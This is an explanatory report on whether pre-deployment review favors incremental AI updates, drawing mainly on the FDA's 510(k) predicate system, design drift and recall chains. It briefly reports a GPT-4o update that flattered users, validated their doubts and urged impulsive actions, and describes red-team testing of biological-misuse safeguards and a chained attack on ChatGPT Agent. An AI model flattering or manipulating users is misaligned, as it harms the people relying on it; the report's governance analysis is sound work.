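# Do Pre-Deployment Reviews Favor Incremental AI Updates over New Architectures?

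## What review before release is and how it could favor small changes

A pre-deployment review is an assessment of a product before its release. A government or an outside evaluator may conduct it, or the developer may do so itself under set rules. In several industries, the depth of the review depends on whether the product resembles something already on the market, so a new design gets a longer review than an improvement to an accepted product, sometimes even when the two carry about the same risk.

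Medical devices in the United States give the clearest example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has two main routes for reviewing devices of low to moderate risk, which differ in whether a similar device is already legally on sale, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. If there is one, the company takes the 510(k) pathway and compares its product with that older device, called the predicate. If there isn't, the company files a De Novo request. The agency aims to decide a 510(k) within 90 days and a De Novo request within 150, counting only the days when the file is under review at the agency, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists standard fees for fiscal year 2027 of $28,653 for a 510(k) and $191,020 for a De Novo request.

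Drugs follow a similar pattern. The regulatory affairs society RAPS lists a fee of $4,600,753 for a new drug application with clinical data and $375,684 for a generic, though fees are only a rough guide to how closely an agency reviews a product. The older product in these arrangements can be called the reference product. Once it has been accepted, a similar product gets a lighter review. A predicate is one kind of reference product, the original drug behind a generic is another, and the "safe reference model" in the European Union's code of practice for AI is a third.

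### Kinds of review

Approval is the most demanding kind of review. The developer has to show, with evidence about the product itself, that it is safe and that it works, and cannot sell it until the authority agrees. The FDA reserves approval for high-risk devices, such as those that sustain life. It aims to decide within 180 days, or 320 if an advisory committee is involved, and charges a fee of $636,732. Even here, a minor change to an approved device can take an easier path, called a supplement, with a 90-day goal and a fee of $44,571.

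Under notification, the developer tells the authority what it is about to release and, in the simplest version, may go ahead unless someone objects. The 510(k) is officially a "premarket notification", but it is stricter than this simplest version because the company must wait for the FDA to find its device "substantially equivalent" to the predicate.

Federal testing of AI models before release is voluntary in the United States. A 2026 executive order set up a 30-day window in which national security agencies can get early access to the most cyber-capable models. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised the framework by early August, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).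 In October the administration dropped its request that American developers withhold unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Voluntary testing can be fairly thorough. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, along with model variants that had some guardrails removed. The testers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

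Developers also assess their own models under safety frameworks they write themselves. A typical framework sets a danger threshold and commits the company to act if tests show that a model has crossed it, but the company can rewrite the commitment. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of these frameworks, quotes one that at first ruled out external release for a model with "high" risk. The later version allows deployment once the developer has validated mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a gradual move toward regulatory approval, in which companies first share their own test results, independent bodies gradually take over the testing, and regulators eventually decide whether high-risk models may launch.

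### What can change in an AI model

To apply any of this to AI, a regulator has to decide when a model counts as "similar" to an earlier one, and that depends on what developers change.

A language model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture determines which operations the computer performs on the text and in what order. The weights are the billions of numbers those operations use, and they come from training rather than being written by hand. In pretraining, the long and expensive stage, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant.

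Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on much less data. OpenAI starts by taking a pretrained base model and fine-tuning it on a broad set of ideal responses, according to its account quoted on Willison's blog (2025, *2nd May 2025*). Engineers call everything after pretraining "post-training", and it often costs less than pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost and presents that as unusually high for an openly released model.

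The same model illustrates a change in architecture. Language models rely on a mechanism called attention, in which the computation for each token draws on the tokens before it. Ordinary attention draws on all of them, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. DeepSeek added a small component that takes little compute and scores the earlier tokens, and the main computation uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the end of a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about one in sixty.

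DeepSeek's engineers built V3.2 from the weights of the previous version, V3.1-Terminus. They first trained only the new component, on 2.1 billion tokens, and then trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion. V3.2 therefore has a new architecture but is also an old model with more training, which makes it hard to classify under any rule that treats those as separate categories.

A deployed AI system also includes components outside the model's weights. Developers usually begin each conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language. They also add software, including filters that catch dangerous requests, search tools, and code that selects which model answers. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) class changes to any of these as "system layer" changes and point out that current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model itself.

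Users still notice changes to the system layer. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to a system prompt to make its Claude models less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, it made their coding worse, and the company removed it four days later. Around the same time, a bug in the surrounding software kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made Claude seem forgetful. Willison (2026) stressed in *24th April 2026* that the models themselves were not at fault. Anthropic's internal tests missed both problems and a third one. InfoQ (2026) gives the reasons: staff were using different builds from the public's, the bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the prompt changes.

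### What a version number tells you

Very little. A version update is a new release in an existing model line, and the developer can number it however it likes.

*OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, from The Next Web, describes GPT-5.5 as a larger change from GPT-5.4 than its name suggests. If that account is right, GPT-5.5 had a new base model, while GPT-5 did not, despite its whole new version number.

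Sometimes a developer updates a model without changing its name. Willison's post mentions that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had five major updates after its launch. One of them, on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Abraham and Bucknall found a more extreme case in "deepseek-chat", the name that outside programmers use to access DeepSeek's model, which covered ten documented releases over nineteen months.

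DeepSeek-V3.2 shows the reverse, a deep change with little visible effect. The experimental release that introduced the new attention mechanism performed about as well on benchmarks as its predecessor, and on one independent test of long texts it scored four points higher. (These were tests of capability and user preference. They do not settle whether the two models are equally safe.)

An outsider could in principle read the release notes instead of relying on the version number. Eight of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish release notes, but only two explicitly flag the changes that matter for safety.

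### Three separate claims

People who worry that review favors small updates usually make three claims, each of which could be true without the next. They say that products similar to earlier ones get lighter review, that this changes what companies build, and that the result is bad for safety or for progress.

Reading the rules, deadlines and fees is mostly enough to tell whether similar products get lighter review. The main mistake is comparing products of different risk. The De Novo route is a better comparison for the 510(k) than full approval is, because comparing the 510(k) with full approval confuses the effect of novelty with the effect of risk. Lighter review can still be demanding. According to the FDA, the average 510(k) submission is now over 1,000 pages long, more than double its length in 2009.

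It is much harder to show that companies build different things as a result. 510(k)s would far outnumber De Novo requests anyway, because most engineering improves on something that exists and only the first device of a type is new. The gap in the FDA's performance report, which has 3,131 510(k)s up for decision and 72 De Novo requests in the fiscal year 2024 group of submissions, is therefore weak evidence. In AI, a developer that has paid for a pretraining run has a strong reason to keep building on those weights, with or without a regulator. The longer De Novo route also doesn't deter every small firm. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* reports that 81% of De Novo submitters in fiscal year 2025 qualified as small businesses, against 51% for the 510(k), though neither figure includes the firms that gave up.

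Better evidence would come from a rule change that made review easier or harder for some products but not others. Researchers could then see whether companies shifted their projects in response. They would need to check that the products themselves had changed, because a company might build the new design anyway and describe it as close to the old one.

Favoring small changes may improve safety but slow progress. If small changes really are safer, plenty of people would accept that tradeoff. To test whether they are, one would compare failures among products of similar risk that went through lighter and fuller review. The FDA reports that in any year, less than 2% of 510(k) devices are subject to a recall (a correction or removal because of a defect or legal violation) in the two more serious classes. That rate is low, but it covers only one year for products that may stay in use for many,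 and it has no comparison group. The effect on progress is even harder to test because it depends on what designs that nobody built would have achieved.

### Why lighter review can make sense

A review is supposed to find out what nobody knows yet. If a new infusion pump differs from a well-understood one only in its battery, years of use have already answered most questions about the rest, so repeating every test would teach reviewers very little. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI evaluation, where an update requires reviewers to re-examine only the evidence whose conditions or assumptions it changes. Task definitions and scoring procedures can often carry over. Claims about the model's outputs need fresh evidence if the model has changed materially, and a fast release schedule does not justify relying on tests of its predecessor.

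Reviewers' time is also limited. The FDA argues that excessive oversight brings cost and delay, and diverts its staff from high-risk or novel devices. This is plausible. If fees roughly track hours of work, a De Novo request takes almost seven times as long as a 510(k), and adding 15% to the work on each 510(k) would take as many hours as the agency spends on all De Novo requests. Heavier review of familiar products could therefore slow the new designs it was meant to put on an equal footing. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defends comparison with a predicate as the right approach for most devices, and says that about 98% of devices that need premarket review go through the 510(k) process.

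Review before release can also delay safety fixes. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its testers combined them with a further attack that worked about half the time and could have let an intruder take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If each change to the product had required a 90-day review first, OpenAI would have had to leave the flaws in place for three months or withdraw the product.

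*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with AI systems that government agencies use, argues that requiring full process for every minor adjustment "would freeze AI deployment". It proposes reserving extra process for changes that significantly affect outcomes, reasoning or the people affected, and suggests that moving to a new architecture might deserve more scrutiny than retraining an existing one on new data.

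This is a strong case for letting security patches and reversals through quickly, but a weaker one for small changes in general. The sycophantic GPT-4o update and the prompt change that hurt Claude's coding were both modest updates to familiar products, and both passed their developers' own checks. Lighter review is justified to the extent that reviewers can predict how a product will behave from its resemblance to an older one. They can usually assume this for a pump with a new battery, but for a language model somebody has to test it.

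## How the medical device pathway compares a new product with an old one

Before 1976, an American company could sell most medical devices without showing them to the FDA first. The Medical Device Amendments, which became law on May 28 of that year, ended this. But hospitals were already using many devices that nobody had reviewed, and the agency couldn't examine them all at once.

Congress told the FDA to sort existing devices into three classes, described in the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014). For Class I devices, such as bandages, general controls like registration and good manufacturing practice are enough. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, also need special controls, like a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III devices sustain life or carry serious risks, and the FDA doesn't know enough to write controls that would keep patients safe. These devices normally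 need premarket approval.

A new device is in Class III by default, even if it appears low-risk. The default does not apply if the FDA finds the device substantially equivalent to a type of device on sale before May 28, 1976, or to one the agency has since moved to a lower class. The new device then takes on the class and rules of that earlier device, called its predicate.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court later gave two reasons for this arrangement. Without it, the makers of devices already on sale would have had the market to themselves while their rivals went through approval, and improvements to old devices would have reached patients slowly. The pathway was therefore meant, in part, to protect newcomers from established companies, though people now suspect it of favoring familiar products.

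The first predicates qualified without individual testing because companies were legally selling them on the qualifying date. Each device the FDA clears can then serve as a predicate for later ones, and a company can choose an old predicate or a recent one. The law rules out only devices that the FDA itself has removed from the market or that a court has found misbranded or adulterated.

### The substantial equivalence test

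Reviewers make the comparison in a fixed order, first checking that the predicate is legally marketed. One predicate is enough, but a company may cite several. For example, a new dialysis catheter might have a tip like one older catheter's and an external section like another's. But if two predicates have different uses, the company can't "split" the comparison by matching the new device's use to one and its technology to the other.

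Reviewers next compare intended use, the general purpose of the device, which they judge mainly from the proposed label. A new disease or patient group on the label counts as a new intended use when it raises a safety or effectiveness problem that the predicate didn't, or makes an existing one much worse. The FDA gives the example of a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue. Selling it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, requires a full approval because the treatment involves a long, maze-like pattern of burns with its own risks. Only about 10% of the FDA's findings of non-equivalence involve a new intended use.

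If the uses match, reviewers compare the technology. The law counts a "significant change in the materials, design, energy source, or other features" as a difference. A device without such a change passes at this point.

If the new device's technology differs from that of the predicate, the older device it is compared with, reviewers have to decide whether the difference raises "different questions of safety and effectiveness". The FDA defines such a question as one that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern for the new device. In one of the FDA's examples, a laser tool for dissecting embryos fails the comparison with a mechanical one because reviewers of the mechanical tool never had to consider how heat would affect the embryo.

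Reviewers examine performance data only for devices that get past this point. They start with the written description and, if it doesn't settle the matter, ask for bench tests such as wear or burst pressure, then animal or biocompatibility studies, and finally clinical data from patients. Since 1997 the law has allowed them to request only the minimum information needed to decide on equivalence. In 2014 the FDA's main device office was asking for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions.

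### One device, two versions

Suppose a company sells an electric trimmer with a small spinning blade, which nurses use to cut dead tissue from slow-healing wounds. It is a Class II device that came to market through the 510(k) pathway. (The trimmer is invented.)

The company first wants to give the blade a new coating so that it stays sharp for longer. The old trimmer is a legal predicate and the intended use is the same. The coating touches the patient, so reviewers treat it as a technological difference. But the questions it raises, whether the material irritates tissue and whether it wears off, also applied to the old blade. The company runs standard laboratory tests, possibly using methods already used to test another marketed device with the same coating. If the results match the predicate's, the FDA clears the coated trimmer, probably without a clinical trial.

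The company then designs a trimmer that vaporizes dead tissue with a laser. The predicate and the intended use haven't changed, but reviewers now have to ask whether heat injures the healthy tissue underneath, a question the blade didn't raise because it gives off no comparable heat. By the reasoning of the embryo example, the laser trimmer is not substantially equivalent. Trial results showing less bleeding and fewer infections wouldn't change that, because reviewers consider the data only after finding that a device doesn't raise different questions from its predicate. The device stays in Class III until the company takes another regulatory route.

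A lot depends on how broadly reviewers phrase the question. If they ask whether the trimmer injures healthy tissue, the laser could go on to the data stage, because the same question applied to the blade. The FDA reports that devices in the pathway commonly differ in technology from their predicates and that it rarely rejects one for raising different questions. This could be because reviewers phrase the questions broadly or because companies with really new designs don't apply, and the rejection figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

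### Changes that need no submission

Some changes never reach a reviewer. FDA regulations require a new 510(k) when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or when it is a major change in intended use. For smaller changes, the company decides that no submission is needed, records its reasons and sells the changed device. The trimmer's maker would probably do this if it moved the power switch. FDA guidance from 2017 treats a software change the same way if its only purpose is to strengthen cybersecurity.

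The company pays no fee and does not have to wait for the FDA, but an FDA inspector may later read the file and disagree. The company is also supposed to compare the device with the last version the FDA cleared, so that a series of small changes counts as one large change. Most Class I devices do not need a 510(k). Under a change control plan, the FDA can agree in advance to particular later changes.

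Premarket approval is stricter about changes. The maker of an approved device has to file a supplement for a change that affects safety or effectiveness. The fee for a significant change to the device's design or materials is $95,510, more than three times the fee for a new 510(k).

### De Novo and premarket approval

If general and special controls could keep the laser trimmer's risks acceptable, its maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new device type in Class I or II. Otherwise, the maker needs premarket approval. On either route, it has to show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

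Until 2012, a company had to submit a 510(k) and have it rejected before it could ask for De Novo classification. Congress removed that requirement in the same law that renewed the FDA's user fees.

The fees in the table are the FDA's for fiscal year 2027. The counts for 2025 come from a search of the FDA's databases by the consultancy Emergo by UL, and the counts for the first half of 2026 come from MedTech Dive.

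| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee | FDA's goal for its own review time | Authorized in 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | 90 days | 3,238 | 1,669 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 | 150 days | 27 | 14 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory committee | 41 | 23 |

The FDA has promised to decide 95% of 510(k)s on time but only 70% of De Novo requests, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. It far exceeded the De Novo goal for requests from fiscal year 2024, deciding 70 of 72 on time, with one late and one still pending.

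For the 510(k) and premarket approval, the FDA and applicants also share a goal for average total time, which includes the days a company spends answering the agency's questions. They missed the 124-day goal for 510(k)s submitted in fiscal year 2024, although the FDA met its own 90-day goal 99% of the time. De Novo requests have no total-time goal, so a company planning a new kind of device has less guidance on how long review will take. MedTech Dive reports that in the first half of 2026, the average 510(k) took about 156 days and the average premarket approval took nearly 599. A few outliers raised the premarket approval average, which had been about 402 days a year earlier.

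Most premarket approvals are for small changes too. The FDA approved 2,210 supplements in 2025, or about 54 for every original approval. It is also not possible to tell how new a device is from its route alone. The FDA counted 124 of its 2025 authorizations as novel, according to Emergo by UL. Even if those included every De Novo grant, original approval, emergency authorization and humanitarian exemption, at least 46 novel devices must have come through as 510(k)s or supplements.

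Approval does not guarantee safety either. More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had serious recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (August 2026).

When the FDA grants a De Novo request, the new device becomes a legal predicate. If the laser trimmer succeeds, a competitor can copy its principle, name it as the predicate and pay the 510(k) fee. The first company has to pay the De Novo fee and produce the evidence needed to create the category. The extra burden therefore falls mostly on the first company to submit a new design, and much less on companies that use the design after the FDA has accepted it.

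### Equivalence and safety

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. She blamed a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the pacemaker's signal to the heart, and sued its maker, Medtronic, under Florida law. The lead was a Class III device, but the FDA had allowed it to be sold in 1982 as substantially equivalent to older leads. Medtronic argued that federal regulation of the device blocked her lawsuit.

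The Supreme Court disagreed, holding in *Medtronic v. Lohr* that the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety", so the FDA's clearance had not imposed a federal design standard that could override state law. The justices noted that the agency spent about 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and an average of 20 on a 510(k).

The Court's figures for review hours are now decades old, and the gap has probably narrowed. Going by today's fees, an approval takes about 22 times as much work as a 510(k), compared with 60 times by the Court's figures. Congress also defined substantial equivalence in law in 1990, after the FDA had cleared Lohr's lead. Under that definition, a device with different technology has to be as safe and effective as a legally marketed one.

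The FDA accepts that the standard is comparative but maintains that safety and effectiveness underlie every decision. Its reviewers rely partly on the agency's earlier judgment that the predicate is safe and effective. This is reasonable if someone examined the predicate closely. But if the predicate was itself cleared by comparison with an older device, the earlier judgment may rest on very little direct evidence, and a finding that the new device is "as safe" carries the same uncertainty.

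The heavier review gives companies some protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many of the state-law claims that *Lohr* had allowed for a 510(k) device. This protection is probably worth a good deal to the maker of an implant, but it seems unlikely to make up for the cost of approval for a wound trimmer.

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to examine the 510(k) pathway. In 2011, the institute's committee recommended replacing it with a system that would combine evidence from before and after a product's release. The committee reasoned that the 510(k) can't become a real assessment of safety and effectiveness as long as the legal standard is similarity to an earlier device. It stressed that there was little good data on whether most 510(k) devices were dangerous, and it did not conclude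 that they were.

The FDA rejected the main recommendation. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device center, said the agency should not eliminate the 510(k) process but was open to ideas for improving it. In keeping with that position, the FDA presented its 2014 guidance as a clearer account of existing practice, with no significant change of policy.

### Reform since 2018

In 2018, the FDA announced plans to modernize the pathway. But Schmitt (2023), reporting in *Expert* on two studies that linked recalls to troubled predicates, noted that only Congress could make major changes to it. One of the FDA's ideas was to publish the names of devices whose predicates were more than ten years old, to push companies toward newer ones. After public comments, the agency moved away from judging predicates by age alone. RegDesk, a consultancy, explains that this is because an old implant may have a long safety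 record, whereas a software device may benefit from a recent predicate.

In September 2023 the FDA instead proposed four practices for choosing a predicate. Lockwood, in *FDA new guidance for predicate devices*, lists them. Companies should prefer predicates that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established methods
- meet or exceed expectations for safety and performance
- have no unresolved safety problems of certain kinds, relating to use or design
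- have had no design-related recall

Following this advice would help keep known defects from spreading. But it would be voluntary even in final form, and it would do little for a company that has no suitable predicate. It could even give companies more reason to stay with familiar products, since a device with well-established methods and a long clean record has almost always been on the market for some time.

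FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) was still a draft in March 2026, according to the agency's page for it. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists it as "under construction", below the two priority lists, along with related guidance on clinical data and on evidence for implants. In October 2026 the agency set out its priorities for the next fiscal year, and the top ones include AI-enabled devices, generative AI and surgical robots, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

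The FDA may start to review generative AI devices differently. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a "competency-based" approach to them, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The name suggests that reviewers would focus more on what a device can do and less on its similarity to existing devices, but this was only a request for comments.

Congress has an opportunity to act in 2027, because the FDA's authority to collect device fees expires on September 30, 2027. The agency and the industry have already drafted an agreement for the following five years. Officials say they want more consistent reviews rather than faster ones, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*. The draft of FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032* sets a total-time goal for a 510(k)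 that starts at 128 days and falls to 112 by 2032. The goal was already 112 days for submissions in fiscal year 2025.

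## How design drift and defects pass from one cleared device to the next

Nobody has to compare a new 510(k) device with the first device in its line of predicates. Small differences can therefore add up to a large one, a process known as design drift. Later devices can also copy a flaw that nobody noticed in an early one.

### The arithmetic of small steps

If each new device is 2% stiffer than its predicate, the 20th new device will be about 49% stiffer than the original (1.02^20 ≈ 1.49). If each is 2% less stiff instead, the 20th will be about 33% less stiff than the original.

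This assumes every change goes in the same direction. If designs got stiffer or softer at random, the typical difference after 20 steps would be only about 9%. But demand often pushes designs in one direction, for example toward larger or thinner parts. The total difference also depends on the length of the chain. Seven steps of 2% compound to 15%, and seven steps of 5% to 41%.

Complications are harder to measure than stiffness. Suppose the original device injures 5% of patients and each successor injures 2% more people than its predicate, so that the first successor injures 5.1%. A trial comparing those two devices would need about 750,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of catching the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. By the twentieth successor, the injury rate is 7.4%, and a trial against the original would need only about 1,500 patients in each group. So it may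 be practically impossible to detect the difference between a device and its predicate, which reviewers look for, but fairly easy to detect the accumulated difference from the original, which nobody has to check.

Drift can also make devices safer. If each device injured 2% fewer patients than the last, the rate would fall from 5% to 3.3% over the same 20 steps. The arithmetic shows only that accepting each device as comparable to the one before it doesn't tell you much about how the first and last devices compare.

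### A metal hip with 95 ancestors

An artificial hip has a ball that turns in a cup in the pelvis. A stem attaches the ball to the thigh bone. In DePuy's ASR XL, both the ball and the cup were metal.

The FDA cleared a version of it on July 2, 2008. *K080991*, a page on the clearance by the consultancy Innolitics, describes this version as a line extension. DePuy was adding cups 64 to 70 mm wide, with balls of 57 to 63 mm, to a range the FDA had already cleared. DePuy provided no clinical data and relied on similarities in design and material. The review took 86 days, according to Innolitics.

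Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the ASR XL back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 different cup components and 15 different balls and sleeves. As RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) describes, their article also examined how the FDA had justified the clearance. The agency found predicates with the same kind of surface, with a metal-on-metal joint, and with similar but smaller balls, though no earlier device had combined all three features.

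Ardaugh and colleagues use the term "split predicate" for comparing different features of a new device with different cleared devices. The FDA allows this and forbids only using one cleared device to match the new device's intended use and another to match its technology. Comparing the features one at a time can't show how they behave together.

The FDA's chain of comparisons ended at three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Their makers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

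Metal-on-metal hips were Class III devices, which normally need premarket approval and clinical evidence. But Congress had temporarily let older types of Class III device use the 510(k) pathway until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or called for premarket approval applications. In 1990, Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for finishing this work. As of December 2012, 19 types could still use the 510(k) pathway.

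In September 2008, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were replacing ASR hips at a high rate. This was two months after the July clearance, so the evidence must have come from ASR hips already in use. By 2010, the registry for England and Wales put the five-year revision rate (the share of patients needing repeat surgery) at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010.

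Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have caught the problem, since the excess was visible in the Australian data after nine months. But later figures from the Australian registry, AOANJRR, suggest that a short trial could have missed it. The registry reports revision rates for two cups that surgeons used with the same stem, the ASR and the Pinnacle. At the first time point in its table, the rates were almost identical, at 1.2% for the ASR and 1.4% for the Pinnacle. Over the next two time points, the ASR's rate rose to 6.5% and then 20.1%, while the Pinnacle's rose to 2.1% and then 2.4%. The ASR's rate eventually reached 44.3%.

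The FDA numbers recall classes in the opposite direction to device classes, so Class I covers the least risky devices but the most serious recalls. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) puts the August 2010 recall in Class II. A study that counts only Class I recalls would therefore leave out one of the best-known device failures of recent decades.

*The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* covers 2,118 hip devices authorized from 1976 to 2020, of which companies recalled 34 (1.6%) because of their design. Of the 51 devices authorized in the year starting May 2019, 32 descended from at least one of those recalled designs. These 32 devices don't necessarily have the same defect. Some devices in the network had more than 200 descendants, so a few recalled designs can be ancestors of many later products that share very little with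 them.

### Surgical mesh and the ProteGen sling

Ethicon's Mersilene mesh, a fabric that surgeons use to reinforce weak tissue, was on sale before 1976. In 1996 the FDA cleared Boston Scientific's ProteGen, a fabric sling that supports the urethra in women with incontinence. Boston Scientific recalled the sling in 1999.

These two products are the ancestors of 61 mesh devices that surgeons implant through the vagina. Over the generations, their purpose changed from reinforcing tissue to holding up the urethra, and then to holding up pelvic organs that had sunk out of place. None of the 61 had clinical trial evidence when the FDA cleared it. The first randomized trials appeared a median of five years after clearance, and as late as 14 years after.

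In 2012, after many reports of harm, the FDA ordered manufacturers to carry out follow-up studies. Researchers later examined 119 of these orders and found that the manufacturer had stopped selling the product in 79 cases and changed its stated use in 26. Only seven studies, covering 11 orders, were recruiting patients, and none had reported results.

Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the predicates of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, going back as far as public documents allowed. A typical mesh cited one predicate, which had entered the market only four or five years earlier. But that predicate had predicates of its own, and when these earlier devices were counted, the typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165.

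Of the 74 meshes whose predicates were public, 52 could be traced back to a mesh from before 1976. For the other 22, the chain of predicates ended at a device with no published predicate. Mersilene alone had 183 descendants in the network.

Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, so one might expect these to be the ones with the best evidence behind them. Zargar and Carr found no public clinical data for any of the eleven. Two dated from before 1976, and six had no summary available that described any evidence. The other three mentioned bench tests, in one case only a test of the pressure at which the mesh burst, and gave no results. (The companies may have shown the FDA more than the public documents contain.)

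One of the three is a "surgical fabric" from Boston Scientific that was cleared in November 1996 and has 103 descendants. Its maker and clearance year suggest that it is the ProteGen sling itself.

The study also shows that recalls are a slow safeguard. Three meshes in the network had serious design or material flaws, and their makers recalled them after three to five years on the market. By then other companies could already have used them as predicates, and the three ended up with 24, 13 and 10 descendants. Of the 74 recent meshes, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of the three, usually about three generations back. The three don't include ProteGen, so the true share with a recalled ancestor may be higher.

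Recalling a predicate device does not undo the clearances that relied on it. The EU's code of practice for AI, by contrast, has a rule for reference models that lose their status. Zargar and Carr acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether later meshes inherited flaws from earlier ones, because companies often describe the similarity between two meshes only loosely.

### Chains of AI-enabled devices

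Medical software has much shorter generations. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. The median predicate was 2.2 years old. At that pace, a chain adds four or five generations in a decade, about twice as many as the meshes did.

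The predicate is often not an AI product. Almarie and colleagues counted 141 different predicates, 50 of them conventional devices. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, found that more than a third of AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 had a non-AI predicate. In radiology, they also found that the task often changed along the chain of predicates.

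In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) followed these changes in 98 programs that help doctors read medical images. The 67 triage programs, which move urgent scans up the queue, all descend from one product, and their functions match it. Six programs that only detect abnormalities descend from another product, and their functions match it too. The 25 programs that help with diagnosis do not fit this pattern.

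One branch starts with OsteoDetect, which the FDA authorized in 2018 to find bone fractures. Transpara, which looks for breast cancer in mammograms, used OsteoDetect as its predicate. Transpara then became the most popular predicate in the branch, mainly for other breast cancer programs but also for one that looks for prostate cancer. Another descendant of OsteoDetect looks for collapsed lungs. In a separate branch, which starts with a program for breast lesions, a company compared its ultrasound tool for coronary artery disease with an ultrasound tool for breast cancer.

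Clearing a program by comparing it to one that does a different medical task may be less dangerous than the hip and mesh clearances were, even though it looks worse. Finding a tumor and finding a fracture have little in common medically, so reviewers can't learn much about one program from the other, and they seem to know it. Innolitics counted 85 devices whose predicate was for a different region of the body. The FDA repeatedly asked for tests of the software's accuracy in the new region, but never for data on patient outcomes. Such a device can legally reach the market because of its predicate, but most of the evidence for it comes from new tests.

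*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records as of November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some several times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for maker, specialty and period, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for those with it.

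Lee and colleagues conclude that the pathway may overlook early failures of AI products. That seems plausible, though publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch too soon. Possibly, these companies instead have more customers, who find and report more faults. The study also leaves out software updates not labeled as recalls, so a company that quietly fixes its model may not appear in the data.

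### Two studies of recalled predicates

Family trees show that a defect could pass from one device to the next. To find out how often this happens, researchers have studied whether devices with recalled predicates are more likely to be recalled themselves. *JAMA* published two such studies on January 10, 2023.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, looked up the predicates of all 156 510(k) devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Of these devices, 44.1% had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

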